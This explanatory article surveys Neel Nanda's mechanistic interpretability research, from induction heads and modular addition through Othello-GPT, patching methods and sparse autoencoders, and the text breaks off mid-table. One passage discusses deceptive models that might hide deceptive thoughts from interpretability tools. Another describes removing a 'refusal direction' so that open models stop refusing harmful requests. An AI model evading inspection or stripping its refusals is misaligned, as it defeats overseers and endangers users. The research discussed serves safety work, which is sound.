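# Neel Nanda's interpretability research agenda, from reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability

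## What did Neel Nanda set out to do, and how did he bring others into it?

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal numbers to explain its behaviour. The field exists because nobody writes a neural network by hand. Training adjusts up to billions of numbers until the network does its task well, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Nanda first pursued ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims for a near-complete account of how a network computes its outputs. Since 2025 his team has instead pursued pragmatic interpretability, choosing safety problems first and judging any method by its results on measurable tasks.

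After graduating from Cambridge and doing several research internships, Nanda joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah on reverse-engineering transformers. He then worked independently, doing research and producing teaching resources. Daniel Filan interviewed him for the AI safety podcast AXRP in early 2023, shortly before Nanda joined DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced him as one of the founding figures of interpretability.

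On AXRP, Nanda compared his work to recovering source code from a compiled program. He wanted to take one trained network and find the algorithms it runs, including the intermediate steps, even if a single model took a great deal of time and effort. He did this partly because he found the work fun and scientifically fascinating. He was also motivated by safety. A future system might behave well because it is aligned with its developers' intentions or because it has learned to deceive them, and its outputs alone may not be enough to tell which.

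### The basic concepts

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer takes input from that list and adds its result back. There are two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's list separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into logits.

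An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with each input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as a passage being in French. Many researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, so the model represents the feature strongly when the activation extends far in that direction.

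Two simple tools rest on this assumption. A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. The researcher runs the model on texts with and without the property, saves the activation x for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive when the property is present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector tests this more directly. The researcher picks a direction v, replaces x with x + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

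A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network one neuron at a time. The superposition hypothesis explains this as a result of networks storing more features than they have neurons. A d-dimensional space has at most d directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles, so a network can store extra features by using directions that overlap slightly. Overlapping features interfere with each other when they occur together, but the interference stays low if most features are absent from most texts.

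### Induction heads

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example in language models comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), in which Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied tiny transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. In a two-layer model, they found a pair of components that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the pair raises the score for "Curie" as the next word.

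The components are attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. At position i a head computes a query qᵢ from the residual stream. It also computes a key kⱼ for position i itself and each earlier position j. It scores each pair as qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the two vectors, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then gathers information from the positions in proportion to those weights and adds it to the stream at i. Queries and keys settle where a head attends, and a separate set of parameters settles what it copies from there. The 2021 paper's mathematics treats these as two separable parts, which makes it possible to follow the sequence A B … A in detail:

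1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends to the position just before it and copies the identity of A into B's residual stream. That stream now holds both the current token, B, and the token that preceded it, A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second A computes a query from the current token, A. Its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at B, where the preceding token was A.
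3. The induction head attends to B and copies B's identity into the stream at the second A, in a form that raises the logit for B.

A model with a single attention layer cannot do this, because B's stream does not yet contain the identity of A when that layer computes its keys. The circuit also works on random strings of tokens that did not appear in training, so it cannot be a store of memorised word pairs. Nanda saw this as a reply to people who held that language models learn only statistical correlations.

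In the follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues investigated whether the circuit matters for in-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier text. They offered six lines of evidence that induction heads may be the main mechanism behind that ability in transformers of any size. For example, the heads form at the same point in training as a sudden gain in in-context learning, visible as a bump in the training loss (the measure of prediction error). A small architectural change that lets shallower models form the heads also gives them in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues describe the evidence as causal for small attention-only models but correlational for larger models with MLPs. Nanda said on AXRP that the team had found the heads in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

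He has also cautioned that people use "induction head" both for heads that follow the algorithm above and for heads that merely behave as if they did, and that these may not be the same heads. The account of induction heads, the field's showpiece, was clear but covered a simple case and left much unexplained. In 2024, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* still listed as open questions why a model has more than one such head and why they appear so abruptly.

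A teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, credits Olah with first noticing the phenomenon, and Olsson, Elhage and Nanda with leading the systematic study of it. Nanda came to believe from this work that tiny models can reveal structures that recur in large ones, and much of his later teaching is based on that view.

### Why interpretability might reduce risk

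In 2022, while at Anthropic, Nanda wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which lists 19 arguments he had heard for how interpretability could reduce existential risk from AI. The list took him one to three hours to write, and many entries overlap. They can be grouped fairly well by who would use the results.

Some arguments concern inspection. Developers could examine a finished model before release, look for signs of deception, or check a model partway through training and stop the run if it seemed misaligned. Others concern training itself. Human raters could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, or a developer could make an interpretability tool part of the training objective. Scientists would benefit from knowing why a model gives a misaligned answer, from better forecasts of sudden jumps in ability, and from real examples of dangers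 that had so far been only theoretical. The remaining arguments are mostly social. Regulators could write stricter rules if audits were possible, rival developers could verify each other's systems, and researchers used to understanding their models might grow uneasy about releasing ones they did not understand.

A small discussion group informally rated the entries, putting general help to alignment research first, auditing for deception second, and help with coordination between rivals last. The members disagreed about whether to use the tools for audits or for training. Nanda favoured audits. He reasoned that a model gets no feedback during training on how it represents its thoughts, so even one that deceives flawlessly in its outputs might be easy to catch by examining its internals. He compared this to aliens reading his mind with tools he knew nothing about. Training the model to pass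 the tool's test may remove that advantage, because optimisation can find ways around the tool.

Others in the group answered that a model could learn to avoid deceptive thoughts when someone might inspect them, by following habits that lead to the bad action without any plan. They preferred to use the tool in training early, because a crude deceiver could not fool it and training would have to produce crude deceivers before sophisticated ones. The disagreement depends on whether optimisation breaks the detector before the detector has changed what the model becomes, and the group had no experiment to settle it.

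On AXRP, Nanda described the usefulness of understanding models as a sliding scale, where partial success still has value. Being able to look for misalignment in one system would be reasonably useful, even if it took a large team two years. A reliable verdict on deception within a day would be more useful, and automated checks that other alignment researchers could run would be more useful still.

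Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticized the list in August 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. His main objection was that for almost any safety goal, a method without interpretability would probably do better. He argued that if DeepMind found deception in a language model, it would more likely be through ordinary prompting than through inspecting circuits. He also argued that researchers could detect the sudden gain in ability associated with induction heads by measuring the loss and asking the model to copy random tokens, and that interpretability explained the gain only afterwards.

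Segerie also doubted that a complete inventory of features would show whether a model is safe. A feature that detects guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns. Danger comes from abilities such as hacking or manipulation, which combine many harmless parts. A deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it, because it may not yet have encountered an opportunity worth planning for. He also pointed to slow progress on easy cases. In one analysis of induction in a two-layer model, researchers refined their hypothesis four times and recovered 86% of the model's performance, measured by loss.

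Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that he saw interpretability mainly as a bet on new capabilities for alignment researchers, which other techniques could build on. In debate, for example, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a judge. A tool that verified what topics a model was processing would let each system challenge the other's internal reasoning too. After an alarming incident, the same tool could help establish whether the cause was deception or a mistake. Shah thought it unwise to derive today's projects too strictly from such uses, because nobody can predict which capabilities years of research will yield. He added that two of Segerie's worries, that the work could help build more powerful AI and that models could learn to trick the tools, apply to any technique for building aligned models.

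Nanda later wrote, in a review of *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, that he largely agreed with Shah and with a similar reply by Richard Ngo. Shah's reply is a fair defence of basic research, but it is a much weaker answer to Segerie's main objection, since only a side-by-side test can show whether interpretability beats a simpler method at a given job. Shah was already losing interest in the manual analysis of circuits for algorithmic tasks and wanted more work on practical problems, where a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail visibly. Nanda's team made the same shift two years later.

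Nanda conceded to AXRP that his work might do harm, and his strongest guess by far for how was that it would speed up AI in general. He mentioned a paper on a rival to the transformer that seemed to draw on induction heads. He worried less about publishing work on small models than about work that debugs the most advanced ones.

### Tools, tutorials and 200 open problems

Nanda wanted more people to join the field, and many of the barriers were practical. Ordinary software for running a language model returns the output but makes the intermediate steps hard to access. His library TransformerLens loads an open GPT-style model, records its internal activations, and lets the user change any of them while the model runs.

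With the library, a beginner can try activation patching in a notebook. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model looks up the location of the Eiffel Tower. They write two prompts, one asking for the tower's city and one asking for the Colosseum's. They save the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then run the Colosseum prompt repeatedly, each time replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. After each replacement, they subtract the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris", which cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as a general push towards European capitals. If a replacement moves the answer towards Paris, that part of the model carries information that matters to the answer.

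Nanda built a set of teaching materials around TransformerLens. He wrote a glossary of the field's jargon and a guide to getting started, and he recorded himself reading papers aloud with a guest. *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which he recorded with the teacher Charles Frye, is meant to be accessible to people who have not read the paper. He also made Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in a range of open models, and he trained and released 12 toy language models with one to four layers.

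His most direct invitation came in December 2022, when Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts with an introduction and nine categories:

- toy language models
- circuits in real language models
- networks trained on algorithmic problems, a category that builds on his own work on modular addition
- superposition
- what happens during training
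- techniques and tools
- image models
- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting for reward
- the features that language models learn

Each problem has a grade. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation, and a D problem is an exciting idea that still needs substantial work to define. The list is longer than its title suggests, and a volunteers' catalogue of it, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 entries. A typical A problem is to work out how a small transformer sorts a list of fixed length. One B problem is to work out how the previous-token head in the induction circuit passes its information to the induction head, including which part of the residual stream the information occupies and whether anything else interferes with it.

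Small models dominate the early categories partly because they are easier to understand. Their inputs and outputs make sense to a person, with little room for complications in between. In a one-layer model, each neuron's output adds directly to the logits, so its effect is immediately visible. Nanda acknowledged the objection that nobody ultimately cares about toy models, but pointed to induction heads as a case where lessons from small models carried over to larger ones. He called his view that such lessons transfer a personal guess, and warned that some techniques that work well on toy models do worse on real ones.

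Uptake was modest if measured by solved problems. *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?*, a question on a prediction market, listed only 12 problems with existing work in July 2023. In the tracking sheet, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, whose latest entries date from 2025, about a fifth of the first 98 problems have existing work listed. Both figures are rough. Contributors report their own work, so the sheet probably misses some, and its entries range from full papers to course projects and hackathon results. The list was also meant to train people, and counting solved problems does little to measure that.

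In mid-2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research published its own project ideas, explaining that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field but no longer reflected what some researchers considered its frontier. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems because it did not cover sparse autoencoders, the method that had drawn much of the field's attention since the list was published. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, succeeded Nanda's list in January 2025. It combined the views of about 30 researchers, including Nanda, from 18 organisations.

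### Mentoring through MATS

MATS is a programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with an established mentor for a project of around three months, which some extend. To help choose his scholars, Nanda has asked applicants to pick a small interpretability question, spend a limited number of hours on it and send him what they find. He has about 50 alumni, according to MATS's profile of him.

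Their papers follow the shifts in his interests. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, was reverse-engineering in the original spirit, a whole project devoted to explaining what one attention head in the small language model GPT-2 Small does across all kinds of text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's score. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect.

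In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues needed far less detail, because they controlled refusal without first working out the circuit that produces it. In 13 open chat models, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests and took a direction from the difference. Removing that direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

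## How much of a neural network could be reverse-engineered?

Ambitious reverse-engineering has succeeded most completely on a network trained only to do modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm the network had learned and used it to explain grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Attempts to reverse-engineer networks that do harder tasks have recovered less.

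### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo P, the numbers start again at 0 after P − 1, so 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, to read "a b =" and output a + b modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

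The learned algorithm turns numbers into angles. Pick a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and place each number a on a circle at the angle wa. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the modulus. The network does this in three steps:

1. The embedding, which converts each input token into its first list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
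2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output parameters compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The network adds up these values for several frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c gets the highest score.

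Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with the single frequency w = 2π/5, or 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 sits at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The second step gives a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588, which is the angle 144°. The third step then scores the five answers:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

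The answer 2 has the highest score by a wide margin. With 113 possible answers, a single frequency leaves almost no margin, because whichever k the network uses, some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. For k = 14, answers that are off by 8 get this score, and those off by 16 get 0.994. Adding the frequency k = 35 lowers the score of answers off by 8, where its cosine is −0.990. For answers off by 16, its cosine is still 0.96, so the network needs a third frequency, such as k = 52, whose cosine there is well below zero. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

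Nanda and colleagues checked this account against both the parameters and the activations. Of 56 distinct frequencies, only six appeared substantially in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. A sum of cosines at those five accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula at a single frequency. The best evidence comes from editing the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, whereas removing everything else reduced it by 70%. If the cosines had merely accompanied some other method, removing everything else should have broken the network. Four more training runs produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each.

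Knowing the algorithm let the researchers use two measures to track it during training. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the key frequencies kept, and excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 epochs the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the training and test losses barely moved. The network was building the circular method alongside its memorised answers. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed what it had memorised.

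The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that penalises large parameters. The circular method fits the training pairs with smaller parameters than memorising does, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. The jump that looked abrupt therefore had a long build-up that could be measured, but measuring it required knowing the finished algorithm, and the researchers had no way to predict when the jump would come.

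Later work has kept the core of this account but found that it applies less universally. Other researchers renamed the algorithm the Clock and found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with only an MLP layer used every available frequency, whereas one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the variants. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already extended the analysis to other operations, such as combining permutations.

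*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network multiplying modulo a prime is doing addition again, this time on exponents. Modulo 5, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 2, so 3 × 4 becomes 2³ × 2², and multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents. Multiplication had seemed to need a messier method than addition because researchers found all frequencies in use at once. The paper traces this result to their choice of coordinates, since only a few frequencies remain when the analysis uses exponents.

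### Othello-GPT

A change of coordinates also cleared up a puzzle about a larger network. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. It received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules, yet 99.99% of its top predictions were legal. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate on normal games was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

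Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the network's activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20% of the time, but small neural networks used as probes got the error down to 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a flexible probe may be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. To address this, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could reach that board.

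Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each square as "mine" or "yours" relative to whoever moves next. The direction for "mine" therefore means black on black's turns and white on white's. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading of that direction on every other move, which it cannot do with fixed weights. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, up from about 75%.

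The simpler description also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. Over 1,000 test positions, the network then made an average of 0.10 errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the earlier, more elaborate method.

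However, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. A shortcut may be enough to find them when few empty squares are left. The edits still worked late in the game, so the network probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends on what "world model" means. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, so the finding isn't limited to one architecture. In 2024, scholars in Nanda's MATS group found evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board using many separate local rules. For example, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied.

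*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such rules. Compact rules described fewer than half of the neurons in one layer well (913 of 2,048). Switching off the neurons tied to one pattern of discs impaired the model's predictions of the moves that pattern makes legal much more than its predictions of other moves. The impairment was only partial, so other mechanisms must contribute.

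Other tests show that models trained on game moves do not always represent the board accurately. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models often recover only enough of the board to work out the legal moves, so they treat different boards with the same legal moves alike. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, a far smaller set. That version could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this fault, although Cao and colleagues found that it assigns about 7% of its probability to illegal moves by the end of the game. It has an internal board that affects its moves, but this is a weaker achievement than learning Othello's rules as a single coherent system.

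### Activation patching, attribution patching and self-repair

Researchers first have to find the parts of a language model that matter for a behaviour. One way is activation patching, as with the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and rises to −1 when the researcher inserts one attention head's output from the Eiffel Tower run. That head's effect is then +3. The method tests cause and effect directly, but each activation needs its own run. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing each one at every position of a ten-token prompt would take 368,640 runs.

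Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these effects together. It uses the gradient of m, which measures how fast m changes when an activation changes slightly:

effect ≈ (activation on Eiffel Tower prompt − activation on Colosseum prompt) · (gradient of m on Colosseum prompt)

Researchers run the model once on each prompt to record the activations. They get all the gradients from one backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust parameters. They can then check the largest estimates with exact patching.

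The estimate assumes that the network responds linearly to changes from its current state, which can be badly wrong for large changes. In 2024 János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind, including Nanda, described two cases where attribution patching overlooks important components, and proposed a corrected version called AtP*. In one case, a head's attention is nearly all on one position. If that position's score is 10 points above the only alternative's, its attention weight is 0.99995. A slight change in the scores hardly affects this weight, so the gradient is close to zero, but a patch that reversed the scores would move almost all the attention to the other position. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and approximates only what follows.

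In the other case, an activation directly makes the right answer more likely but also makes it less likely through its effect on later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either can make an important component look irrelevant. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that opposing effects show up separately. These extra passes still take far less computation than patching every component.

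Exact patching can also mislead because of self-repair. When researchers remove a component, later ones often change their output to compensate. If a head adds 2 to the correct logit and later layers restore 1.5 after its removal, the measured effect is only 0.5. This can happen without any dedicated backup. In GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression head lowers predictions made by earlier components. When a researcher removes one of those components, the head has less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. Cody Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair occurs across model families and sizes, but that it is partial, varies between prompts and sometimes overshoots. A small measured effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and no fixed correction will recover the true effect.

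### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

In December 2023, the Google DeepMind team published *Fact Finding*, a direct attempt, led by Nanda, to explain a language model's knowledge at the level of neurons. The researchers gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They chose to study facts because they expected the model to store them in heavy superposition, since there are always more facts worth storing.

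The team located the process fairly well. The first two attention layers move the first name to the surname's position. Five MLP layers then turn the full name into a representation from which a linear probe can read the sport, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. In the simplified circuit Google DeepMind extracted, the five MLP layers produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

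The hard part was explaining what happens inside those five layers, which have about 50,000 neurons. The layers cannot just add up evidence from the first and last names. A purely additive neuron that fired for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also have to fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

The team's simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise whole names. For example, a neuron that computes "is Michael" + "is Jordan" − 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative, responds only when both names are present. If many such neurons worked independently, the five layers would not need one another, and the same neurons would matter for every fact about a person. But cutting the connections between the layers hurt performance, and nine facts about Michael Jordan depended on largely different neurons. The team noted that self-repair might make the second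 result less reliable. They also found that the neurons feeding the later heads typically did only about a quarter of the combining of names, and earlier layers did the rest.

The team then considered whether the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. If so, the sport should be unreadable in the early layers and then suddenly become readable. Instead, probe accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and the early layers already responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. The layers did partly scramble the names, so a weaker version of the idea may be true, but the team found no good way to test it.

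A few parts could be understood on their own. One neuron responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", so even this neuron was not purely about baseball. The later stage of recall also combines several independent mechanisms. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that each mechanism contributes to the answer, and the model produces the correct answer because their contributions add up on it.

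*Fact Finding* reports that the project mostly failed, after a total of six or seven months of full-time work. It attributes the failure to memorised facts having little structure to discover. Addition follows a rule, but knowing Tim Duncan's sport does not help a model work out George Brett's, so training can store the links between athletes and sports in any dense arrangement that works. The paper recommends treating the look-up as a black box and studying how models represent and use the retrieved facts, with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders, which became the field's next major attempt at reverse-engineering. It treats the result as evidence against explaining everything in a model, but says partial explanations should still be useful. Nanda later said the project helped move him away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

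### AlgZoo

If memorisation were the main obstacle, tiny networks that follow a clear rule should be easy to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, published a test of this in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

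| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC has an unusually strict standard for explanations. Researchers must deduce the network's accuracy from its parameters, without running it on sample inputs. For full understanding, the coincidences that the explanation relies on, plus any remaining surprise at the network's accuracy, must total no more bits than the optimisation that went into selecting the network. An easier target is to estimate the accuracy at least as well as random sampling would with the same amount of compute.

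For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checked each one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so ARC could not do this for the 432-parameter network and looked for features instead. It found one neuron that roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others that track the maximum with one number left out. These features suit the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the handmade design.

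Nanda and colleagues did not hold their account of modular addition to this standard, and an explanation can be useful without meeting it. But it is a reasonable test for anyone who wants a near-complete account of a language model, since language models do these tasks easily. Readers who took up ARC's challenge have described more of the 432-parameter network's behaviour, but Hilton still called the models in the collection uninterpreted in his talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* at the end of August 2026.

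## Why did his DeepMind team adopt sparse autoencoders and then cut back on them?

Nanda's team adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they seemed likely to separate the overlapping features that had made *Fact Finding* hard. The team cut back on them in March 2025, after SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests and other groups had reported similar failures.

SAEs are appealing because, under the superposition hypothesis, a researcher may be able to recover each feature's direction even if single neurons mix several features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) set out this reasoning and started a wave of work on SAEs. SAEs also need no labelled examples, so they might find features that nobody had thought to look for.

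### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a latent, and latent j has its own direction dⱼ. Given an activation x, the SAE does two things:

1. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, z = ReLU(W x + b). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or fires with some positive strength.
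2. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in those proportions, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, where c is a constant.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every activation, which would be no easier to read than the activation itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used typical sizes. Its dictionary for the small open model Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, 32 times the length of the residual stream, and between 80 and 320 of them fired on an average token.

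To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the texts on which it fires most strongly, or have a language model read them and write a description. Researchers hope the latents match the features that the model under study uses, but the loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction.

### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

The sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent, with a direction of length 1, should fire at strength a. If it fires at strength z, its share of the loss is (a − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2. If a = 2 and λ = 1, the latent fires at 1.5, so the reconstruction is too weak.

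In early 2024, Nanda's team introduced Gated SAEs to fix this. One part of the encoder determines whether a latent fires, and another determines how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer reduces the strength of the latents that fire.

JumpReLU SAEs, which the team introduced that July, do the same job more simply. Each latent has a learned threshold θ, and the encoder sets any value below θ to zero and leaves any value above it unchanged. With θ = 1, a stray response of 0.4 becomes 0 and a real response of 2 stays at 2. An ordinary ReLU could remove the stray response only by lowering both. The team also changed the penalty to count how many latents fire, regardless of how strongly. Because this count changes in jumps, training has to use an approximate gradient.

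Both designs gave better reconstructions for the same number of active latents, but the reconstructions were still poor when judged by their effect on the model's predictions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though converting to compute was hard to do well, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

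### Gemma Scope

In August 2024, the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents in total. Training them took about a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, far more than most academic groups could afford.

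Gemma Scope let outside researchers study SAEs without training their own. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone type in a sentence and see which latents fire. Gemma Scope also made it much easier to check whether SAEs were any good, and some of the most damaging evidence against them came from the Gemma Scope SAEs.

### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a group at DeepMind that included Nanda, published their negative results on SAEs in March 2025. They had put a lot of work into the method but had no list of a language model's true features to check the latents against. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already be useful for some task people cared about for other reasons.

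The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) disguises it. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They added four kinds of jailbreak to harmful prompts. They also made some prompts harmless while leaving the alarming text in place, for example by asking only how many words it contained.

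The team also tested the probes on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, meaning ones that differ in kind from the training data. These came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless disguises, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may rely on incidental cues that separate the two training sets. A sparse probe uses only a few latents. If those stood for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should have been more likely to rely on what makes a request harmful and to keep working on new data.

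The results were the opposite. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Same kind of data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
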